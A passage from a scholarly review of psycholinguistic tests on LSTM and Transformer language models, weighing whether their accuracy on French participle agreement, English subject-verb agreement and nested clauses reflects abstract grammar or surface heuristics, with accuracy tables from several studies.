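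The new heuristic also solves the 2021 paper's own example of a group 0 sentence, *Le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées*, because the noun before *que*, *offres*, is plural. Li and colleagues had presented sentences like this one as requiring a more abstract representation, but a rule about neighbouring words is enough. Any claim that a group of sentences requires abstraction therefore depends on which heuristics were considered.

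This heuristic meets the definition of a surface heuristic because it uses only the order and identity of words, but the label is debatable. The heuristic also describes almost correctly where French puts the object of a relative clause, and it fails only when something separates the object from *que*, as the federation does in the example above. A network that followed it would have learned something specific about relative clauses, whereas "agree with the last noun" could apply to any sentence.

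With five heuristics there are six groups, and group 0 shrinks from 3,149 sentences to 987. All five heuristics give the wrong answer on these 987. An example would be *Le musée expose les vases de cristal que le roi a offerts* ("The museum displays the crystal vases that the king gave"). The first noun (*musée*), the last noun (*roi*), the last word that shows number (*a*), the noun before *que* (*cristal*) and most of the words marked for number are singular, but the participle *offerts* has to agree with the plural *vases*.

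The Transformer still chose correctly in 73.8 percent of these sentences. An appendix to the same paper gives 76.1 percent for the Transformer and 40.2 percent for the LSTM. The Transformer's result is stronger evidence than its 74.1 percent in 2021, because a model that only copied the number of the noun before *que* would have scored 69 percent on the old group 0 but would score 0 on the new one. The 69 percent can be worked out from the 2,162 sentences that left the group. The other four heuristics did not change, so these must be the sentences where the noun before *que* gives the right answer, and they made up 69 percent of the old group.

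The results for group 1 lead to a similar conclusion. Three-quarters of the 2,870 sentences in the new group 1 moved up from the old group 0, so the noun before *que* is the only heuristic that works for them. If either network relied on that heuristic, it should do much better in group 1 than in group 0. The Transformer scored 77.9 percent in group 1, less than two points higher than in group 0. The LSTM scored 37.4 percent, slightly lower than in group 0.

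This also shows a weakness in the formula with *p*. With five heuristics and *p* = 0.40, it predicts 52 percent for the LSTM in group 1, which is nearly 15 points too high. Its predictions for groups 2 to 5 are within five points of the LSTM's accuracy. The LSTM evidently does not use all five heuristics equally, and seems to make little use of the noun before *que*. The formula still summarizes fairly well how accuracy falls with difficulty, but it doesn't describe what the LSTM computes.

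Neither result rules out a sixth heuristic. One could keep adding conditions, such as "take the noun before *que*, but skip a noun that follows *de* if an earlier noun is plural", and shrink group 0 further. But each new heuristic would have to be more specific to this construction and would come closer to identifying the object. The Transformer did no worse on the sentences that stayed in group 0 after the fifth heuristic was added than on those that left it, which counts against its relying on that heuristic.

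### Subject-verb agreement with the same sorting

In the follow-up, Li and colleagues also applied the five heuristics to ordinary subject-verb agreement. They took 27,582 sentences from the same books, all with at least one object relative clause between the subject and its verb. One of the hardest opens with *Ce soir* ("Tonight") and is about men whom the speaker has posted on a road that the king must follow, so two relative clauses stand between the subject and its verb. The main verb, *prendront* ("will take"), is plural because its subject is *hommes* ("men"). But the first noun, *soir* ("evening"), the last noun before the verb, *roi* ("king"), and the noun before the nearest *que*, *route* ("road"), are all singular, as are most of the words that show number.

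The subject and verb in this test are eleven words apart on average, compared with five for the object and participle, yet both networks did much better on it. The Transformer scored 98.9 percent and the LSTM 94.3. Both beat the best heuristic, which was again to agree with the noun before *que* and scored 91.6. Agreeing with the first noun scored 83.7 percent, higher than on participles, and agreeing with the last noun scored 77.5, which was lower. This is expected, since the subject tends to come early and a whole clause follows it.

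| Group | Participle sentences | LSTM | Transformer | Subject-verb sentences | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (easiest) | 32,149 | 95.3% | 99.2% | 14,708 | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 12,711 | 85.9% | 96.5% | 3,799 | 95.2% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 9,159 | 71.9% | 91.6% | 4,189 | 91.3% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 10,621 | 62.2% | 87.6% | 3,166 | 84.8% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 2,870 | 37.4% | 77.9% | 1,451 | 81.2% | 96.8% |
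| 0 (hardest) | 987 | 40.2% | 76.1% | 269 | 74.7% | 94.1% |

As in the participle test, accuracy falls with difficulty, and the LSTM's falls faster than the Transformer's. Li and colleagues write that the LSTM is below chance in the hardest cases, but their appendix shows that this is true only of participles. On subject-verb agreement, the LSTM is right in 74.7 percent of the sentences where all five heuristics fail, about the same as the Transformer's score on the hardest participles.

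This is hard to reconcile with the view that LSTMs can only follow surface patterns, because a network that used only these five heuristics would have scored 0 on the 269 hardest sentences. The LSTM most likely did better because it had seen many more examples of subject-verb agreement, which appears in nearly every sentence of the training text, while the participle construction appears in about one in 290. The LSTM seems to need far more examples than the Transformer to get past the surface cues, which again suggests a difference of degree. The Transformer does better on the rare construction, but this could reflect either faster learning or a different kind of knowledge.

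### The excess of plurals in the hardest sentences

Sorting the sentences by heuristics also largely sorts them by grammatical number. In the participle test, 94 percent of the sentences in group 5 have a singular participle, while 99 percent of those in group 0 have a plural one. In the subject-verb test, 91 percent of the sentences in the easiest group have a singular verb, and 96 percent of those in the hardest group have a plural one.

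The skew comes from how the groups are made. Singular words are more common than plural ones, so a heuristic that picks the wrong word usually picks a singular one. When the right answer is also singular, the heuristic succeeds by luck and the sentence counts as easy. For a singular sentence to be in group 0, the first noun, the last noun, the last marked word, the noun before *que* and the majority number must all be plural while the object is singular, which almost never happens in real text.

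Both networks are much better at singular participles than plural ones. In 2021 the LSTM got 96.4 percent of the singulars right and only 51.6 percent of the plurals, while the Transformer got 98.9 and 83.5 percent. The Transformer's advantage is almost entirely on plurals, where it leads by almost 32 points, compared with 2.5 on singulars. Singular participles are more frequent in French, and the singular is the unmarked form. A network that strongly preferred the singular and used no heuristics would do well in the easy groups and badly in the hard ones. A program that always answered "singular" would score 94 percent in group 5 and 1 percent in group 0. The LSTM's decline from group to group is therefore weak evidence that it follows the heuristics Li and colleagues listed.

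There is independent evidence that an LSTM can treat one grammatical number as its default. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) examines the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues trained. It divides the network's score for a verb into the part that comes from the subject and the parts that come from elsewhere, including constants fixed during training. The scores of plural verbs depended strongly on the subject, but those of singular verbs did not. The paper concludes that the singular is built into the network's weights as a default. A French LSTM with the same default would get many singular participles right without identifying the object.

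Even so, whether a model defaults to singular or plural may depend on the kind of sentence. When Lakretz and colleagues tested the same English LSTM on sentences like "The boys near the car greet", it did slightly better with a plural subject and singular attractor (92.0 percent) than with the reverse (87.2 percent). They suggest this is because plural verb forms are more frequent in English.

The published French figures allow a partial check of whether plural number alone makes group 0 hard. In the follow-up, the LSTM got 57.2 percent of plural participles right across all groups. If number were the only difficulty, the LSTM should have scored about 58 percent on group 0 and the Transformer about 86 percent. They scored 40.2 and 76.1 percent, so group 0 is harder for both networks than its number alone would make it. But the drop from the LSTM's overall score of 82.1 percent to 58 percent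 accounts for more than half of its full drop to 40.2 percent, and the figures don't show how much of that larger part is due to a preference for the singular. Plural sentences are concentrated in the hard groups, so the low average for plurals may itself reflect misleading word order.

Even if the LSTM defaults to the singular in *Le nombre d'offres que le directeur a …*, it has still failed to use the plural of *offres*. A default matters most when the network has no clear information about the object's number by the time it reaches the participle. In that case, the LSTM may have lost the object's number, or never connected it with the participle, rather than relied on the first noun, the last noun or any other listed cue.

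Accuracy by group, measured separately for plural and singular sentences, would distinguish these explanations. Li and colleagues report accuracy by group and by number, but not the two together. If the LSTM merely prefers the singular, it should get about the same share of plurals right in every group. If word order misleads it, it should do well on plurals in group 5 and badly on those in group 0. The published scores can't settle this, because the LSTM's 95.3 percent on group 5 as a whole is compatible with anything from roughly 20 to 100 percent on the group's 1,900 or so plural sentences.

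Singular sentences with misleading plurals would be even more informative, because the two explanations predict opposite results for them. In *Les auteurs de l'offre que les directeurs ont acceptée* ("The writers of the offer that the directors have accepted"), the participle is singular, but all four 2021 heuristics predict the plural. A network that follows those heuristics gets the sentence wrong, while one that defaults to the singular gets it right. Group 0 of the follow-up contains only about ten singular sentences, too few for a reliable score, so researchers would have to write more.

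In a talk the year after the first paper, *Assessing the ability of neural language models to abstract syntactic representations*, Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2022) still listed frequency bias among the open questions. Their follow-up suggests another way to settle it, by changing how often singular and plural nouns occur in each construction of the training text and retraining the networks. Making plurals as common as singulars should raise the LSTM's low scores in group 0 if they come from the frequency of the singular, but should help much less if they come from misleading word order.

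## Tests with meaningless, reversed and shuffled sentences

Retraining a network on altered text is the most direct way to find out which cues it relies on, but it is slow and expensive. Researchers more often alter only the test sentences, so that one surface cue no longer indicates the right answer. If accuracy then drops sharply, the network probably depended on that cue, unless the change also made the sentences harder in some other way. Li and colleagues made three altered versions of their French test. The table shows how each one changes *Les offres que le directeur a acceptées* ("The offers that the director has accepted").

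| Version | Example | Cue that no longer helps | Cues that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless (nonce) | Les omelettes que le professeur a attachées ("The omelettes that the teacher has attached") | Which words usually go together | Word order and the number of every word |
| Reversed (mirror) | L'offre que le directeur a acceptée ("The offer that the director has accepted") | The singular being the usual answer | Word order and word meanings |
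| Shuffled | directeur a Les que offres le acceptées | Word order | Which words occur and how many are plural |

### Meaningless sentences

A network can sometimes use meaning to choose the correct verb form. In "The dogs in the neighbourhood bark", a network that has learned that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't can choose the plural verb without working out which noun is the subject. To remove this cue, Gulordava and colleagues made nine versions of each sentence, replacing every noun, verb, adjective, adverb and numeral with a random word of the same category and the same grammatical features. One sentence that began "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds".

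Articles, pronouns and prepositions stayed in place, so some sentences still contain easy cues. In the example, *it* and *stays* are both singular, and the second verb needs the same ending as the first. In some of the Italian sentences, adjectives between the two agreeing words have the same number as both, so a network could copy the number of the nearest adjective.

| Language | LSTM on nonsense | Drop from the original sentences, in points | LSTM limited to five words, on nonsense | Counts of five-word sequences, on nonsense | Always the more frequent form, on nonsense |
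|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 85.5% | 6.6 | 78.0% | 52.8% | 54.1% |
| English | 74.1% | 6.9 | 58.2% | 43.4% | 42.5% |
| Hebrew | 80.8% | 13.9 | 77.5% | 61.7% | 63.1% |
| Russian | 88.8% | 7.3 | 85.7% | 56.8% | 54.0% |

A model based on counts of five-word sequences did about as well as always choosing the more frequent form, because it had almost never seen the nonsense sequences. The LSTM did far better in all four languages, so it had learned something that applies to new combinations of words. It's less clear how much of its success came from tracking long-distance agreement. In Hebrew and Russian, an LSTM that could see only five words at a time scored within about three points of the full LSTM. The two agreeing words were about four words apart on average, so the five-word window often included the first one.

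The English average also combines two opposite changes. When a clause stood between subject and verb, accuracy fell from 89.6 to 68.7 percent. When the sentence joined two verbs with a word like *and*, accuracy rose from 67.5 to 82.5 percent, because the replacement words were less ambiguous than originals such as *need*, which can be a noun or a verb. On sentences with a clause in between, accuracy also fell by 21 points in Hebrew, but by less than one in Italian. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021), a later essay from the same team, concludes that the networks "must extract syntactic rules at a rather abstract level". That is plausible for Italian, but the English and Hebrew LSTMs lost much of their accuracy on the sentences where the subject is hardest to find.

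People also lose accuracy on nonsense sentences, so a moderate drop is not evidence that a model hasn't learned a rule. Accuracy among Italian speakers who completed the same sentences fell from 94.5 to 88.4 percent, a loss of 6.1 points, compared with 6.6 for the LSTM.

Li and colleagues used the same method to make three nonsense versions of each French sentence. They replaced participles only with participles of other transitive verbs, and they avoided words such as *données*, which can mean "data" or "given". Each new word has the same number as the one it replaces, so the four heuristics produce the same answers and every sentence stays in its difficulty group.

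| Group | LSTM on nonsense | Change from original | Transformer on nonsense | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (easiest) | 94.3% | −2.1 | 98.3% | −0.7 |
| 3 | 80.3% | −3.7 | 93.5% | −1.6 |
| 2 | 63.2% | −3.3 | 89.1% | −0.4 |
| 1 | 53.0% | −2.7 | 84.0% | −0.2 |
| 0 (hardest) | 32.3% | −2.6 | 69.1% | −5.0 |

The Transformer's largest drop was in group 0, but it was only about as large as the differences between the model's three trained copies. The Transformer still leads the LSTM there by 37 points, compared with 39 on the original sentences. Knowing that people accept offers rather than numbers therefore explains little of the Transformer's success on the hardest sentences, or of its lead.

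Part of the loss in group 0 may come from ambiguous sentences rather than a failure of the network. In *le village de lampes que le voisin a …* ("the village of lamps that the neighbour has …"), *que* can grammatically refer to either *village* or *lampes*. Because the sentence is nonsense, its meaning doesn't show which is intended, so even a perfect speaker of French would sometimes guess wrong.

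A network could use gender to choose the correct participle in some sentences, though Li and colleagues don't discuss this. Suppose the choice is between *mangée* and *mangées* ("eaten"), which are both feminine, and the nouns are *village*, which is masculine, and *lampes*, which is feminine plural. Only *mangées* agrees with either noun, so a network that keeps track of gender could choose it without knowing which noun *que* refers to. This shortcut doesn't work when both nouns have the same gender, so comparing the two kinds of sentence would show how much it matters.

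### Why BERT did worse on English nonsense

The French result seems to conflict with Lasri and colleagues' finding that BERT fell close to chance on meaningless English sentences whenever an attractor came between subject and verb. Their nine templates come from *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018), a widely used English test by Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen. They filled each template with random words to make 10,000 sentences, half singular and half plural. Examples include "The gift in the origins reflects" and "The passion that identifies the sellers binds".

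| | French test | English test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Transformer that reads from left to right | BERT, which sees both sides of the missing verb |
| Agreement | Object and participle | Subject and verb |
| Sentences | Taken from books, with the content words replaced | Short templates filled with random words |
| Articles | *le*, *la* and *les* show the noun's number | *the*, *my* and *their* don't |
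| Ambiguous words | Excluded | Included, such as *cage*, which can be a noun or a verb |
| Attractors | Only in some sentences | In every sentence of four templates |

The greater share of sentences with attractors doesn't explain the difference. In "The plate near the glasses breaks", the first noun matches the verb in number, the last noun doesn't, and there are as many singular words as plural ones. The French method would sort this sentence into group 1 or 2, where the French Transformer scored at least 84 percent on nonsense sentences.

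Goldberg ran the same version of BERT on the English nonsense sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, so the model and the language stayed the same. BERT chose correctly in 83 percent of 383 sentence pairs. Most of these had no attractor, but on the 63 pairs with one attractor it still scored 81 percent. With only 63 pairs, the margin of error is at least ten points either way, but that isn't enough to account for a drop to near 50 percent. The sentences themselves must therefore explain much of the difference.

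The most likely reason is that the sentences adapted from real text contain more clues. They keep function words such as *it*, and BERT can also use the words after the verb. In the four templates with attractors, the verb comes last, and only the nouns and the verb of any relative clause show number.

Ambiguous words do not fully explain the drop in accuracy on meaningless sentences. In a follow-up, Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022, *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*) removed words that could be either noun or verb, along with very rare and very common words. They gave sentence pairs from the nine templates to 270 people and to BERT. People, like BERT, made more mistakes on the meaningless sentences. Their accuracy seemed to fall most in the templates with attractors, but BERT's drop in those templates was generally larger.

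Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT often did better on word sequences taken from its own training text than on other meaningful sentences, which suggests that it had partly memorised them. When they replaced single words in sentences that contained attractors, replacing the subject had little effect, but replacing the verb could greatly reduce BERT's accuracy. The French participles are also random verbs, yet the French Transformer coped with them. Running a left-to-right Transformer on the English templates would show how much of the difference between the French and English results comes from BERT and how much from the templates.

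### Reversing singular and plural

In the original French test, 65 percent of the answers are singular, which helps a network that prefers singular forms. To remove this advantage, Li and colleagues made a mirror set in which they switched the grammatical number of every object, its modifiers and its participle, so that 65 percent of the answers are plural.

| | LSTM, original | LSTM, mirror | Transformer, original | Transformer, mirror |
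|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 80.8% | 59.8% | 93.5% | 81.3% |
| Singular answers | 96.4% | 90.6% | 98.9% | 91.8% |
| Plural answers | 51.6% | 43.5% | 83.5% | 75.8% |

Both networks lost far more accuracy here than on nonsense sentences. Li and colleagues suggest that networks predict frequent forms more easily, but say they cannot clearly explain the size of the drop.

Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the larger share of plurals. If each network had kept its original accuracy on singulars and on plurals, that change alone would have lowered the LSTM's score to about 67 percent and the Transformer's to about 89. Both networks scored between seven and eight points below those figures. Accuracy also fell on singular answers, which a preference for the singular can't explain.

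The remaining drop probably comes from the sentences getting harder. Li and colleagues don't report this; it is an inference from their group 4 example, which changes the number of only the object and the words that depend on it. *Les offres que les directeurs ont acceptées* ("The offers that the directors have accepted") becomes *L'offre que les directeurs ont acceptée* ("The offer that the directors have accepted").

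| The participle takes the number of … | Original (right answer: plural) | Mirror (right answer: singular) |
|---|---|---|
| the first noun | *offres*, plural: right | *offre*, singular: right |
| the last noun | *directeurs*, plural: right | *directeurs*, plural: wrong |
| the last word that shows number | *ont*, plural: right | *ont*, plural: wrong |
| the majority of words that show number | plural: right | plural: wrong |

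The sentence has moved from group 4, the easiest, to group 1. Other sentences move the opposite way. *Les offres que le directeur a acceptées* is in group 1, and its mirror version, *L'offre que le directeur a acceptée*, is in group 4. But the original test has about three times as many sentences in group 4 as in group 1, so more sentences can get harder than easier.

One heuristic takes its answer from the last word that shows number, which is normally the auxiliary, *a* or *ont*. It was right 60.3 percent of the time on the original sentences. The mirror set leaves the auxiliary unchanged but switches the right answer in every sentence, so the heuristic should be right only about 40 percent of the time there.

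The mirror set therefore tests both a preference for the singular and resistance to misleading words. On singular answers, the Transformer's error rate rose from 1.1 to 8.2 percent and the LSTM's from 3.6 to 9.4 percent. Misleading plurals, such as *directeurs* and *ont* in the example above, may explain part of the rise in both networks. On plural answers, the Transformer led by 32 points, as it had on the original test. Li and colleagues report the mirror scores by number but not by difficulty group, and breaking them down by both would separate the two effects.

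### Shuffled sentences

For the last version, Li and colleagues shuffled all the words before the participle. Shuffling destroys the sentence's grammar but keeps the same words, so a network can still count singular and plural words. Each sentence stays in the difficulty group it had before shuffling.

| Group | LSTM, shuffled | Change from original | Transformer, shuffled | Change from original |
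|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (easiest) | 87.0% | −9.4 | 88.0% | −11.0 |
| 3 | 73.6% | −10.4 | 73.9% | −21.2 |
| 2 | 52.0% | −14.5 | 54.8% | −34.7 |
| 1 | 35.3% | −20.4 | 37.4% | −46.8 |
| 0 (hardest) | 30.2% | −4.7 | 32.6% | −41.5 |

The Transformer's lead over the LSTM almost disappeared when the words were shuffled. The Transformer scored 70.4 percent overall and the LSTM 69.0. Both scores are close to the 70.0 percent that comes from choosing singular or plural according to the majority of the words that show number, a heuristic that ignores word order. The Transformer's advantage on real sentences must therefore depend on word order.

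The LSTM lost 4.7 points in group 0, which is less than the differences between its three trained copies, so it seems to gain little from word order on the hardest sentences. It lost 20 points in group 1, so it uses word order there.

The shuffling experiment shows that the Transformer uses word order, but it doesn't show whether the Transformer follows a linear or a hierarchical rule. Shuffling breaks up phrases and clauses, but it also disrupts every linear rule except counting. For example, a network that always copies the number of the noun just before *que* follows a linear rule and gets the group 0 sentence *Le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées* right. Its accuracy would also fall after shuffling, because *que* could then be anywhere in the sentence.

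Shuffled text is also unlike the well-formed French the networks learned from, in which a string such as *directeur a Les que offres le* never occurs. Both participles are very unlikely after such a string, so a general preference for the more common form could decide the comparison. Some of the drop may reflect this unfamiliarity rather than the loss of a particular cue.

A better test would reorder sentences in ways the grammar allows. "The keys behind the cabinet are new" and "Behind the cabinet the keys are new" contain the same words and need the same verb. The subject rule predicts the right verb in both, while the first-noun and last-noun rules each fail on one.

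### Common and rare verb forms

Replacing words at random also changes how common the words are and how well they fit the sentence, and both affect accuracy. Wei and colleagues found that BERT's error rate was 3.2 percent on natural sentences and 16.8 percent on nonsense sentences. They also found that BERT made far more errors when the wrong verb form was more common than the right one. Common verbs differ from rare ones in many other ways, so to isolate the effect of frequency, they trained new copies of BERT on text in which they controlled how often 60 verbs appeared.

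1. They removed every sentence containing any of the 60 verbs from the training text.
2. In one set of experiments, they put back equal numbers of singular and plural examples, from 1 to 10,000 of each per verb. The error rate fell steadily as the number of examples rose.
3. In another set, they held one form of each verb at 100 or 1,000 examples and varied the other from 1 to 10,000. The more common the competing form became, the more often BERT chose it wrongly.

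BERT began to recognise whether a verb form was singular or plural only after about 10 to 100 examples. A person could learn from one sentence, such as "All of the dogs dax", that *dax* is plural. Wei and colleagues could not determine why BERT chose the wrong form when that form was much more common, even though it had the information to choose correctly. Frequency may override an agreement rule that BERT has learned, or BERT may not have learned the rule for those verbs.

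A verb can also be common in general but unlikely in a particular sentence. Newman and colleagues give the example "The senators that the skater ___ are young". BERT preferred *like* to the correct *likes*, but it preferred the correct singular forms *meets*, *encounters* and *sees*, the verbs it ranked most likely in that position. A random verb is almost always unlikely in a nonsense sentence, so some of the errors on nonsense may come from the implausible verb and not from difficulty in finding the subject.

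*Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of language model research, reports that agreement accuracy varies with the subject noun, but that the noun's frequency doesn't seem to be the reason.

Frequency does not fully explain LSTMs' preferences either. Jumelet and colleagues found that an English LSTM defaults to the singular. They also tested which verb form it would choose if only the subject counted, or only the network's fixed constants. Their test sentences, such as "The boys near the car greet", had attractors that differed in number from the subject.

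| What Jumelet and colleagues kept | Singular subject, plural attractor | Plural subject, singular attractor |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 87.2% | 92.0% |
| Only the influence of the constants | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Only the influence of the subject, without the constants | 60.5% | 100% |

When its prediction depended only on its constants, the LSTM chose the singular almost every time. A plural subject alone was enough to produce a plural verb. The singular was the default even though the plural forms of the tested verbs were more than five times as common in the training text. A French LSTM's preference for singular participles therefore need not come from their frequency, and making plurals more common in the training text might not remove it.

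The studies of BERT and of this English LSTM show that neither kind of network chooses verb forms from grammar alone. Without further evidence, the effects of frequency and default preferences can't distinguish Transformers from LSTMs.

### Heuristics as stages in learning

Trained networks may keep traces of simpler strategies that they used earlier in training. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested Transformers at many points during training. The models had between 14 million and 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each size trained from different random starting points. Some test sentences were simple, like "The athlete knows", and others had a second noun, like "The athletes near the bike know". Michaelov and Arnett tracked scores separately for each combination of singular and plural nouns instead of averaging them all.

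1. At first the models chose whichever verb form was more common. They preferred *is* to *are*, which is less than half as common in the training text. For other verbs they preferred the plural form, since *know* is about twelve times as common as *knows*.
2. After roughly 128 to 512 training steps, they began to follow the noun just before the verb. Accuracy on the less common verb form rose where that noun had the same number as the subject. Accuracy on the more common form fell where it had the opposite number.
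3. Accuracy then rose for every combination until the end of training.

The average score hardly changed during the early steps, while the scores for individual combinations rose and fell sharply. This pattern was less stable in the smallest models, and some verbs did not follow it.

Michaelov and Arnett suggest that such heuristics may partly explain how models produce grammatical text. In ordinary writing, words that agree are usually close together, so a model that uses only the last few words will get most agreement right. Researchers usually treat heuristics as a confound, because they let a model pass the test without knowing the grammar. On Michaelov and Arnett's view, heuristics are a large part of what the model has learned, and researchers should study them rather than only try to eliminate them from tests.

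Nonsense sentences remove word associations as a cue. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) proposes that such associations, in the form of familiar subject-verb pairs, might help a learner discover the agreement rule even if no sentence in its training data distinguishes that rule from the alternatives. To test this, the researchers trained networks on artificial languages in which some noun-verb pairs are much more common than others. For each verb, they left 10 of the 40 nouns out of its training sentences to see whether the networks could apply agreement to new pairs.

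The heuristic explanation works best for the early stages of training. It accounts less well for accuracy on attractors at the end of training. For example, a model must choose *know* after "The athletes near the bike", but the previous-word rule gives the wrong answer. Memorising longer sequences could give the right one, but this doesn't help in nonsense sentences, as the five-word counts showed. To succeed on attractors in nonsense sentences, a model needs at least a pattern over word categories, which may still be linear.

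Michaelov and Arnett present their study as exploratory. It covers only English, one family of Transformers, and attractors in prepositional phrases. They leave open whether the models follow word-sequence statistics or just take in longer and longer contexts. The study included no LSTMs, so it doesn't show whether they go through the same stages. If they do, an LSTM that does badly on rare French participles might still be following nearby words, while the Transformer has moved past that stage. Tracking how both networks do on each difficulty group during training would test this.

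## Agreement in nested clauses, and the comparison with people

In "The keys to the cabinet are", a network has to store the number of one subject until the verb. When one clause interrupts another, a second subject appears before the first subject's verb. The network then has to store two numbers and match each with the right verb, so nested clauses are a stricter test than attractors such as "cabinet".

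### Two agreements open at once

*Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) extended the 2021 test mentioned earlier to more Transformers, again with an LSTM for comparison. The short pattern is "The keys that the man holds are", and the long one is "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". The table goes through the long sentence from left to right.

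| Next words | Subjects still waiting for a verb | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The keys | *keys* | Store "plural" |
| that the man | *keys*, *man* | Store "singular" without losing "plural" |
| near the cabinet | *keys*, *man* | Ignore the number of *cabinet* |
| holds | *keys* | Use the number of *man*, the more recent subject |
| are | none | Use the number of *keys* |

The short sentence skips the third row, so it is much easier to solve by word order. A network could get both verbs right without representing the nesting by making the inner verb *holds* agree with the last noun before it and the outer verb *are* agree with the first noun. In the long sentence, the last noun before *holds* is *cabinet*, so this method gives the wrong form of *holds* whenever *cabinet* and *man* differ in number.

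Lakretz and colleagues varied the number of every noun and labelled each version by its nouns in order, with S for singular and P for plural. PSP is "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", and SPS is "The key that the men near the cabinet hold is". In both versions, matching the inner verb to the first noun, the last noun, the last word that shows number or the majority number gives the wrong form, so these verbs would belong in group 0 of the French test.

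### Where each network fails

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* starts from a prediction about LSTMs, which carry a distant subject's number in only a few units. While those units are storing the outer subject's number, the network should have no reliable way to carry the inner subject's number across a distance. It should still get the inner verb right when that verb comes directly after its subject, because other units track the number of the most recent noun.

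An LSTM trained on Italian behaved as predicted. On long nested sentences whose subjects differed in number, it usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject. It made almost no errors when the second clause followed the first instead of interrupting it, as in "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", so length alone did not cause the errors.

The 2022 study ran the test in English on the LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained and on four sizes of GPT-2.

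| Network | Short sentences | Long sentences |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Over 20 percent errors on the outer verb, fewer on the inner verb | Below chance on the inner verb in both PSP and SPS |
| GPT-2, four sizes | Almost no errors on the inner verb; on the outer verb the largest model was close to perfect, and the others made at most 20 percent errors | Below chance on the inner verb in PSP |

All five networks stayed above chance on the outer verb of the long sentences, although it is further from its subject than the inner verb is from its own. This result counts against distance as the explanation and is what one would expect from a network that keeps the first subject's number but loses the second's.

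The Transformers were clearly better than the LSTM on short sentences, but not on long PSP sentences. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that Transformers share the LSTM's weakness. Results from RoBERTa, a more heavily trained version of BERT, support this. Both sizes did well on short sentences, with error rates of at most 30 percent, but fell below chance on long PSP and SPS sentences, even though RoBERTa has access to the words after the verb.

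A preference for plural verbs probably explains part of the GPT-2 result. All the left-to-right English networks made more errors when the correct verb was singular, as it is in PSP. In SPS the nouns around the inner subject are just as misleading, but the correct verb is plural, and GPT-2 did not fall below chance. GPT-2 chose the singular inner verb almost perfectly in short sentences, however, so the preference alone can't explain the failure, which seems to depend on the misleading nouns as well.

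Not all Transformers have the advantage on short sentences. Two Italian Transformers scored below chance on the outer verb in these sentences, well behind the Italian LSTM. Lakretz and colleagues attribute this to too little training.

### Longer sentences and deeper ones

Deep nesting is rare in ordinary text, so a network might fail on it for lack of examples. In *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) ruled out this explanation by training networks on an artificial language. Each sentence listed its nouns first and then their verbs in reverse order, so a sentence with three levels ran noun 1, noun 2, noun 3, verb 3, verb 2, verb 1. Filler words that were neither singular nor plural could separate them. The researchers controlled the frequency of nesting and the amount of filler separately, so they could vary depth and length independently.

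They trained six types of recurrent network, including LSTMs, and tested them on up to ten levels of nesting with up to 32 fillers in each gap. The networks extended agreement to longer gaps than they had seen in training. With a single noun and verb, for example, an LSTM trained on gaps of up to 16 fillers also handled gaps of 32. None reliably extended it to deeper nesting. Even networks with a built-in stack failed, although a stack returns the most recently stored item first, the order that nested verbs require.

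These LSTMs therefore learned a rule that holds across every distance tested but only to a certain depth of nesting, so it is abstract in one of the senses set out earlier but not in another. In sentences nested more deeply than those in training, they often got the innermost verbs right and sometimes the outermost, but did badly on the verbs in between. People also have trouble with middle verbs. They tend to accept a doubly nested sentence with its middle verb missing, such as "The keys that the guard that the visitors like are heavy", where *carries* should follow *like*.

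The study included no Transformers, so it can't show that they would do better. It shows only that giving a recurrent network plenty of nested examples is not enough to teach it unlimited nesting.

### Instructions and practice

The claim that people do better than these networks rests on an experiment in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies*. Sixty-one Italian students read 540 sentences each, one word every half second, and pressed a key when they noticed an error. A third of the sentences had a verb with the wrong number. Like the LSTM, the students made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. On the inner verb of the long sentences, they were only marginally above chance (p = 0.028).

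That is a thin margin for contrasting people with machines, and the comparison is uneven. The students read Italian, while the Transformers that did well on short sentences were tested in English. The students looked for errors in complete sentences, while the networks compared two verb forms. The students also had instructions, 40 practice sentences at the start of both sessions, and feedback after every answer, while the networks were given the beginning of a sentence with nothing before it.

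Andrew Lampinen made this last objection in 2024. Lappin describes Lampinen's experiment with 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla, a Transformer that DeepMind introduced in 2022. Lampinen put either two or eight example sentences before each test sentence.

1. With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex nested sentences.
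2. With two examples, the larger model beat people on almost all the nested structures.
3. With eight examples, both models improved significantly.

Two examples contain less information than the students received, so the models had no unfair advantage in practice. Two sentences also could not teach a model English agreement from scratch. More plausibly, they show it what kind of text to expect, because a nested sentence without context is unusual and could continue in many ways. But the gain from eight examples makes it unclear how much of the success comes from a rule the model had already learned and how much from a pattern it picked up from the prompt.

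Michaelov and Arnett cite the same paper as evidence that Chinchilla often fails at harder grammatical tasks. Both descriptions can be true, because a model can make many errors on sentences where people make at least as many.

The reply removes the best evidence that Transformers can't handle long nested sentences, which makes it possible again that they have a rule that LSTMs lack. But the experiment tested only Chinchilla, which is vastly larger than the English LSTM with its two layers of 650 units. An LSTM can also read example sentences before a test sentence, and these results don't show whether that would help it. When both kinds of network took the same tests under the same conditions, the Transformer's lead was large on short nested sentences and much smaller on long ones.

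### Tests of newer models

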